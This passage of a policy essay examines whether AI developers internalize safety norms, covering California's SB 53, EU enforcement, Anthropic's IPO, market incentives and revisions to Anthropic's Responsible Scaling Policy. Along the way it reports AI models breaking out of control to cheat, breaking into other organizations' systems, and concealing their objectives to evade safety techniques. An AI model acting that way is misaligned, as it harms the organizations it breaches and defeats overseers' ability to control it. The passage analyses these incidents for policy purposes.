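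The incident is very close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about models evading human control. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California nevertheless concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable given the law's definitions of four kinds of incident. Theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A third kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth requires no actual harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident fits this fourth definition best, but still not easily, because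 the model broke out in order to cheat.

The bill's sponsors accepted changes that narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The changes limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, OpenAI lobbied against it, and several technology trade associations opposed it or demanded amendments. OpenAI may not have asked for the narrower definition of an incident, but it was among the opponents the change was meant to satisfy. A year later, OpenAI's own models behaved in a way that the definition did not cover.

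California could not compel OpenAI to report the breach under SB 53, but the company disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Disclosure without a legal duty is some evidence of a reporting norm, because the law cannot explain it. The evidence would be stronger if the companies could have kept the incidents secret. Hugging Face, a victim, had strong reason to go public, and after OpenAI's disclosure, a rival that stayed silent risked looking worse if someone else later revealed its incident.

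In its August request for a stricter law, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organization's security and accessing its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to Constantin, no other major developer had asked for changes to SB 53 before.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025, warning that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the costs. But SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so the stricter rules would affect small competitors only if legislators also lowered the threshold. The argument is stronger for large rivals,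 because OpenAI had already spent heavily on safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make the others spend too. Kimura accepted that the rules might still be necessary.

A company that sincerely held the norm would also want its rivals bound by it, since otherwise it would bear the costs alone, so the request to California does little to separate the two explanations. How OpenAI now describes its past is more revealing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company "has supported" SB 53 but does not mention that it first lobbied against the law. He does admit that OpenAI now backs some other bills it had not endorsed before. A company that prefers to be remembered as a supporter of a safety law must think that opposing one has become embarrassing.

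Lehane also called for a duty to give prompt written notice to organizations that a model has broken into. OpenAI had not told Australia about the Medicare breach before September, though it could have done so without a law, so its conduct had fallen short of the standard it was recommending.

In November 2026, the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to strengthen. Under the law's approach, which the report calls "trust but verify", companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. This cannot work for incidents that the government never hears about.

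Europe had a better legal basis for acting, on paper. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if nobody gets hurt. But the Commission took time to respond publicly. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence".

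In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

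### Other states and the federal government

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. In the July essay *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says New York's law shows that other states could adopt California's approach, and credits Illinois with adding independent verification of key disclosures. The Illinois law therefore restores something close to the audits that California dropped. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws gradually add up to a national standard. The process resembles a norm cascade among states, but the laws cover largely the same developers, so three laws that require the same framework from OpenAI are not three signs that it has internalized safety norms.

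Federal policy has relied on both voluntary arrangements and pressure. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that gives the government early access under these conditions may be following a norm, but it also knows that the Commerce Department can force it to withdraw a model. In early November, The Information reported that the administration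 was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders can't object to breaches of a standard they haven't seen, so such a standard can't easily become a public norm.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted it with a weaker law, the sponsor test would apply directly, because observers could see whether developers kept doing what California had required.

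### Who decides what counts as compliance

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, examines how American employers responded to civil rights law, which prohibited discrimination but left employers to work out how to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed that they were paying attention to the law whether or not they treated workers more fairly.

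*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that federal judges increasingly took the existence of such structures as a sign that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether the structures worked. Judges were especially likely to defer to the structures when a case depended on things they could not directly observe. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates. Her theory explains how a policy that a company keeps for show, an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, can become the legal definition of compliance.

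According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for companies' disclosures. Developers write the frameworks the state will judge them against, and they must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which are largely their own practices. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to avoid duplicating rules such as the EU Code, so that work done under another framework would count in California. The final law allows something similar only for incident reporting, where California may accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own.

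The legislature defends SB 53 as codifying good practice. It found in the law's text that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The office of Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, likewise said in a California State Senate press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". On this view, it makes sense for the law to take its content from the companies, because they know most about the technology. The danger Edelman identified arises later, if regulators accept the documents as proof that the work is being done.

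Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It describes how the company tests for these risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, and said it would reflect the company's view of best practice even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

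Splitting the documents has a legal advantage. A developer with a single framework risks a fine for breaking any promise in it, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less. With two documents, Anthropic can keep its ambitious promises in the policy and limit the compliance framework to those it is sure it can keep. This could help preserve the safety norm, because the company can aim higher than the statute requires without being fined each time it falls short. It could also let the company abandon the norm without legal consequence. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and if only the compliance framework is legally binding, SB 53 had no bearing on that decision.

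It is uncertain whether courts would uphold the division. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description well. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot choose which of its safety policies the law applies to. If courts instead accept the company's own label, they will let the company decide which of its promises are legally binding, directly confirming Edelman's prediction.

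In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The word "quietly" is important because SB 53 lets a developer abandon almost any commitment if it publishes the change and a justification. This restrains developers because colleagues and critics can respond to a published reason, but it protects the practice of explaining decisions much more than that of holding back a dangerous model.

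Europe's rules leave companies less freedom, but Edelman's theory partly applies there too. Signatories of the Code sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it consistently, and the AI Office prefers to try dialogue first. Officials who spend a year helping a company improve its documents may find it awkward to reject them later. However, in its information requests, the AI Office told two of its most cooperative signatories that their disclosures were insufficient, which suggests that it has not so far come to accept disclosure as compliance.

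### Conduct beyond the duty

The best evidence about developers' motives comes from models the law does not cover. Anthropic provided an unexpected chance to gather such evidence in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

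A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic presumably still counts as a large frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the limit, but its legal duties apply mainly to the models above it. For the others, the law does not require a transparency report or adherence to a framework, and reporting critical incidents is encouraged but optional. The whistleblower protections cover general-purpose models of any size, so an Anthropic safety employee who reported a catastrophic danger from a smaller model would still be protected.

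Anthropic describes publishing detailed system cards with new models as its normal practice, and did so in 2026 for models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If most of the year's models were below the limit, much of this reporting went beyond what California required. The practice also predates the law. This is what one would expect from a developer in the habit of testing and reporting, and it counts against the idea that SB 53 had reduced Anthropic's reporting to the legal minimum.

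Anthropic may have had reasons other than an internalized norm to publish these system cards. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10²⁵ operations, so a model could fall outside California's law and still require a full report to the AI Office. After that report, a system card would take little extra work. Outsiders also believed that the models were larger than they were. If Anthropic had released one without a system card, critics would probably have accused it of breaking the law, and the company would have had to reveal its training compute to defend itself. Customers may also expect the cards. These reasons do not make the practice insincere, but they would also apply to a company that did not care about the norm.

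Better evidence of internalized safety norms would be a developer doing something that neither California nor Europe requires and that customers would not notice, such as reporting a near miss in an internal test of a small model. Anthropic's October account of Claude's unintended actions on real websites comes fairly close. One of the cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's line of smaller models, and nobody suffered the kind of injury that would make an incident reportable in California. But the police complaint about delay in that case shows that the company, although it went beyond its duty, acted more slowly than the people affected thought it should.

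Kaplan's figures also show how a legal definition can diverge from the norm it codified. The commitments developers made in Seoul were not limited to models trained with a certain amount of computing power, and developers tested models because of their capabilities. As training becomes more efficient, SB 53 will apply to fewer of the models that matter unless legislators revise it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. If developers keep testing models that fall below SB 53's computing threshold, they will be continuing the practice without a legal duty to do so.

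California has made it easier to identify developers that do more than the minimum. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813*, describes the assessors as "effectively super-auditors" who can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum requirements. OpenAI endorsed both bills before Newsom signed them. Inviting these assessors in when no law requires it, and publishing unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones, would be much stronger evidence of an internalized norm than publishing a legally required framework.

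## What investors and customers expect

A developer that invites assessors in when no law requires it may hope to be rewarded for a good result. Business partners can make a practice nearly universal by making it a condition of doing business. Most mortgage lenders require fire insurance, for example, so nearly every borrower buys it. If customers, lenders, insurers and shareholders likewise refused to deal with a developer that had no safety framework or ignored the one it had, the developer would keep and follow one even without a regulator. After enough contracts, its managers might stop thinking of the framework as optional.

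When investors and customers press a company on safety, they hold the norm, and the company at first only responds to incentives. But they may want something different, such as a product that does not harm them or an investment that does not lose money. The two kinds of demand should lead to different behaviour.

| Audience | If it demands adherence to a framework | If it only wants a safe product or investment |
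|---|---|---|
| Corporate customers | Ask about the framework before buying, and can cancel if the developer breaks it | Ask about errors, privacy and data security |
| Government buyers | Require a framework from every bidder | Set terms for their own use of the model |
| Lenders | Treat a breach of the framework as a breach of the loan | Look at income and debts |
| Insurers | Charge less if the developer follows its framework | Limit or exclude cover for AI |
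| Shareholders | Vote for resolutions on compliance, and sell after a breach | Buy and sell on expected profits |

Outsiders may miss some of these signs because contracts, loan agreements and insurance policies are usually confidential. Share prices, stock market filings, surveys and lawsuits are easier to examine.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before first selling shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who delays a profitable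 model can therefore cite a legal duty. But the purpose is too broad to require the company to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, and directors could weaken the policy while still claiming to pursue the purpose.

Shareholders would have little power to stop such a delay. The public can buy only Anthropic's Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries the other 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board through another special share, and business partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no vote.

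This arrangement protects managers whether they put safety or returns first. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to follow its framework more strictly could propose a resolution but still be outvoted. At companies where the founders control the vote, the share of outside investors who support a resolution is more informative than whether it passes. Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks by early December, so its new shareholders had hardly had time to propose a resolution.

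The trust could restrain the founders, but its strength is uncertain. Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety, while Lichtenberg's profiles of the four current trustees describe careers in global health, national security, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

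In June, before the share structure was public, Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* an argument that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The founders' share largely rules out a veto by vote, but investors also have power because Anthropic needs so much money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Unless income covers the difference, the company will have to raise more, and investors can refuse or set conditions.

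Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. If they did, strong demand hid the effect. The final price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the IPO price, while US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

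These investors accepted a structure that lets managers forgo profit, but not necessarily for that reason. Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which could reassure an investor who cared only about returns.

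Analysts can also value good governance without asking whether a company follows its safety framework. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before the filing became public, scored the company's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the details were known. The open questions, which would matter to investors in any company, were whether the founders would have control, whether the trust would keep its status and whether the corporate conversion was complete.

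### Warnings and share prices

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to risks. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It also warned that its models, which increasingly carry out its safety research, could undermine that research if they are misaligned.

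Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a frank list of dangers does not commit them to reducing those dangers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic apparently did not expect that willingness to attract investors. A company that expected its share price to rise if it made sacrifices to follow its framework would have had reason to emphasize its willingness to do so.

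A stock market listing could still strengthen the framework through securities law, which lets shareholders sue over materially false statements. If Anthropic told investors it was following the framework, and its shares fell when a hidden breach came to light, the damages could be far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. By suing, shareholders would help enforce the framework even if they cared only about their money.

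Investors can also push a developer in the other direction. OpenAI disputes the Financial Times account, relayed by Constantin, that it broke up its preparedness team to streamline itself before a listing. If the account is correct, OpenAI must have thought investors would prefer a simpler organization to a separate team for catastrophic risks. In September, Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a market debut "ill-advised", while Anthropic was still preparing for its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown.

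The first market reaction to a safety decision by the newly listed Anthropic was favourable. On 30 November, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

It is harder to tell whether they were rewarding caution. The delay was already partly known, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) had reported in October that the filing disclosed a training delay of more than a month. Nolan also reports that rumours circulated over the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Investors who believed them might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model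 was unusually powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that its warnings advertise how good its products are.

Economists usually test such reactions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the whole market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, which they can compare with the share's usual fluctuations. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, and had gained 17% on one of them. Six days is far too little history to say whether a 7% rise was exceptional.

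### Insurance

Insurers can make an industry safer by charging careful companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but they can do this only for risks they are willing to cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. The developer would then bear most of the loss, or the victims would if the developer could not pay.

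The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some corporate policies. A blanket exclusion applies whether a model comes from a careful or a careless developer, so it gives developers no reason to follow a framework. Better evidence of a norm would be a policy that costs less, or covers more, when the developer follows its framework and an outside auditor confirms it.

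### What corporate customers ask for

Companies that buy AI care about some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, conducted in the first half of 2026. Of the organizations surveyed, 55% named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as their main challenge in adopting generative AI. Privacy and security were a challenge for 53%.

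Customers' safety concerns are mostly about dangers to themselves, while frontier safety frameworks mainly address dangers to everyone else. A hospital that buys a model suffers directly if the model invents a dosage or leaks patients' records, but gains almost nothing if the developer tests whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. The hospital may hope that the developer runs the test, but it has little reason to pay more for it or to check that it was done. Even strong demand for safe products could therefore leave most of a framework without commercial support.

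The interests of customers and the public overlap more when the danger is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, could do the same while working for a customer, who might be sued for it. As companies give agents more access, they may start to ask how developers monitor those agents. Their questions would support the parts of a framework that deal with loss of control and security, but probably not its biological thresholds.

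Anthropic's governance may already win it some business. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists the company's public benefit status, its trust and its steady publication of safety research among its selling points for regulated industries. But InterCapital puts coding first, and estimates that Claude has 42% to 54% of corporate use in that area, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. This is an investor's account, and it doesn't separate customers who chose Claude for Anthropic's governance from those who chose it for its coding. A bank's written reasons for choosing a supplier would show whether governance mattered, as would a contract that let the bank leave if Anthropic broke its policy.

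The spread of Chinese models is more direct evidence that some buyers do not require a developer to have a published safety framework. In November 2026, The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. None of the twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks is Chinese.

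Customers may still have tested the models carefully for their own purposes, which would show that they want a safe product. They can also run a downloaded model on their own computers, which may ease their worries about privacy. The House report recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work because of where they came from. A rule based on safety frameworks would also exclude an American developer that had none, and would admit a Chinese developer that adopted and followed a good one.

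Cheap competitors could also make existing customers less tolerant of safeguards. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much more cautious about dangerous questions. She wondered whether the companies would rethink some of those guardrails as they competed with open Chinese models that would probably answer anything.

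On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. A handful of plaintiffs cannot represent more than a billion users, and they objected to a slowdown rather than to safety testing. But the suit shows a legal risk in any shared norm of restraint. If several developers agreed to hold back models above a certain threshold, customers could call this an agreement to limit supply. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

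### The Defense Department's objection to limits

In the best-known clash between a frontier developer and a customer, the customer also objected to too much restraint. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on federal use of Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

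Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections, because of the dispute.

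Anthropic kept to its limits even though a very powerful customer was punishing it for them. This is good evidence of a norm because the company chose to keep them despite the harm to itself. However, these were limits on how a customer may use a model, while a frontier safety framework mainly governs how the developer tests and protects the model. A company could be firm about customer use while relaxing its own testing and protections. The extra protections that customers might demand also differ from a clause about safety testing. A company that depends on Claude would presumably want to know what happens to its service if the government acts against Anthropic again.

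Other developers watching the dispute would learn that firm limits can lose them government business, and that even a favourable court ruling may not settle the matter. They would not necessarily conclude that they should drop their tests for severe risks, since the department had not objected to those.

### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that market pressure can spread good practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he thinks this "Race to the Top" works. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined partly because of some responsible practice. When these candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, rivals almost always become much more interested in it. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

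The mechanism is plausible because few people can build frontier models, and each can choose between several employers. A researcher may also care about biological weapons in a way that a hospital's purchasing department does not. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he does not say how many recruits passed on the message or how many practices rivals then adopted.

The order in which companies published their frameworks, with Anthropic first, fits his account. It also fits other explanations, since governments were asking for voluntary commitments in the same period and the companies could read each other's documents.

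Better evidence would come from inside the rivals. Their recruiters may have recorded why candidates turned them down, and managers may have cited those reasons when approving a new safety practice. Amodei's explanation would look strong if the practice followed the complaints by a few weeks and rivals ignored similar practices that no candidate had mentioned. The equivalent for customers would be a sales team's report of losing a contract because a competitor had a better framework.

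If good practice attracts recruits, a company that weakens its policy should lose some of them, and its rivals should feel freer to relax. People in AI safety do seem to judge Anthropic this way. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. The protesters mainly objected to using AI to build more capable AI, so they may have cared less about whether the company was following its framework. Still, researchers and employees seem more demanding than investors or customers.

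### After Anthropic weakened its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pause commitment. The change offers a rough natural test of whether customers and investors had treated that commitment as a condition of doing business. If they had, its removal should have cost Anthropic revenue, funding or market value.

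No such loss is visible. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, sets the policy change beside the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion. Inquisitr dates the higher figure to a funding round in May. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relies on public reporting, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. He attributes the slower growth mainly to weaker models, strong competition from OpenAI and problems with data retention in Claude Fable, and does not mention the policy change as a cause.

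But growth this fast could hide a penalty. If the policy change had reduced the May valuation by 5%, the company would otherwise have been worth about $1,016 billion, and nobody looking at the rise from $380 billion would have noticed the $51 billion difference. Private funding rounds also happen months apart, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted when the policy changed.

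The dispute with the Defense Department also came to a head in the same month. It may have cost Anthropic government sales, but it may also have impressed other customers who liked seeing a supplier stand up for its principles. Either effect could have hidden a reaction to the policy.

Even a clear rise in value would have more than one explanation. Some investors may have seen the pause commitment as a risk to their returns and welcomed its removal. Others may never have believed that Anthropic would pause, so removing the commitment would not have changed their expectations. Customers who cared about the change might have thought the new version was better overall, or decided that no competitor was safer.

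By the formula used earlier for weighing signs, the result should change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose the observer starts with a 0.2 probability that customers and investors demand adherence to a framework, and that the chance of seeing no loss was 0.7 if they do and 0.95 if they do not. These illustrative numbers would lower the estimate to about 0.16. The purchases of Chinese models are stronger evidence, because those buyers had a choice and took a supplier without a framework.

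## Rewriting a framework when it becomes costly

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause, so it did not violate its framework. Any developer can avoid a violation this way, which makes a revision harder to interpret than clear compliance or breach.

Frameworks are supposed to change. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison promise updates, and Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. Companies that take their frameworks seriously and companies that find them a nuisance will both revise them often, so a revision is weak evidence of either attitude until one knows whether it made the rule stricter or looser, and when. If a company drops a rule just as it is about to become burdensome, its managers have evidently considered not following it, so they did not take it for granted.

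Two earlier changes to Anthropic's policy show that even the timing of a change can be hard to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its three-month deadline for a round of evaluations by three days. The new version of the policy doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, where previously the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic first put that standard into effect the same month. Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic published them, but each made a rule easier to meet when the company was having trouble meeting it or would soon have to.

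### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The old Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3, for instance, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund compare the old policy with version 3.0 in detail, and the main differences follow.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
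|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Higher safety levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, though Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 | Safeguards for the next capability level only |
| Status of the safeguards | All presented as Anthropic's own commitments, with an exception in a footnote | A few unilateral commitments, with the rest recommended to the whole industry |
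| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Reporting | System cards and occasional longer reports | Risk Reports every three to six months as well |
| Future safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

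Anthropic's unilateral commitments, which apply whatever competitors do, are relatively modest. The company will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a model becomes capable of high-stakes sabotage, such as manipulating how its successors are trained, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how the company monitors them. If a model can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The last two commitments only require the company to explain what it is doing and to work toward goals, so they could hardly force it to stop.

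Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the rewritten policy, it begins with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar.

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it now reports more than before. Its Risk Reports cover released models and internal models that it thinks pose significant extra risks. Anthropic says the reports will also describe any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. However, the policy requires outside review only if a report covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. The company had already begun pilot reviews that the policy did not require.

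By July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions, and the first three did not restore the pause commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The old commitment was valuable because it limited this freedom, which every company already has. Version 3.2 improved oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

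The Roadmap produced some early results. By April, Anthropic had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them. This suggests that a nonbinding public target can still lead to work, although launching a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to provide.

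The timing of version 3.0 gives reason for suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the old threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write an affirmative case, a document explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement.

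In this instance, though, Anthropic was not avoiding the paperwork. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with that announcement. The more expensive requirements, such as security against foreign governments, applied to higher levels, and Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It therefore revised the policy partly because it expected the old one to constrain it.

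### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. By its own account, this mostly failed because the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but does not show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

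Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it would eventually need may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

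Anthropic argues that pausing alone under these conditions would do more harm than good, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence what happens next. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real.

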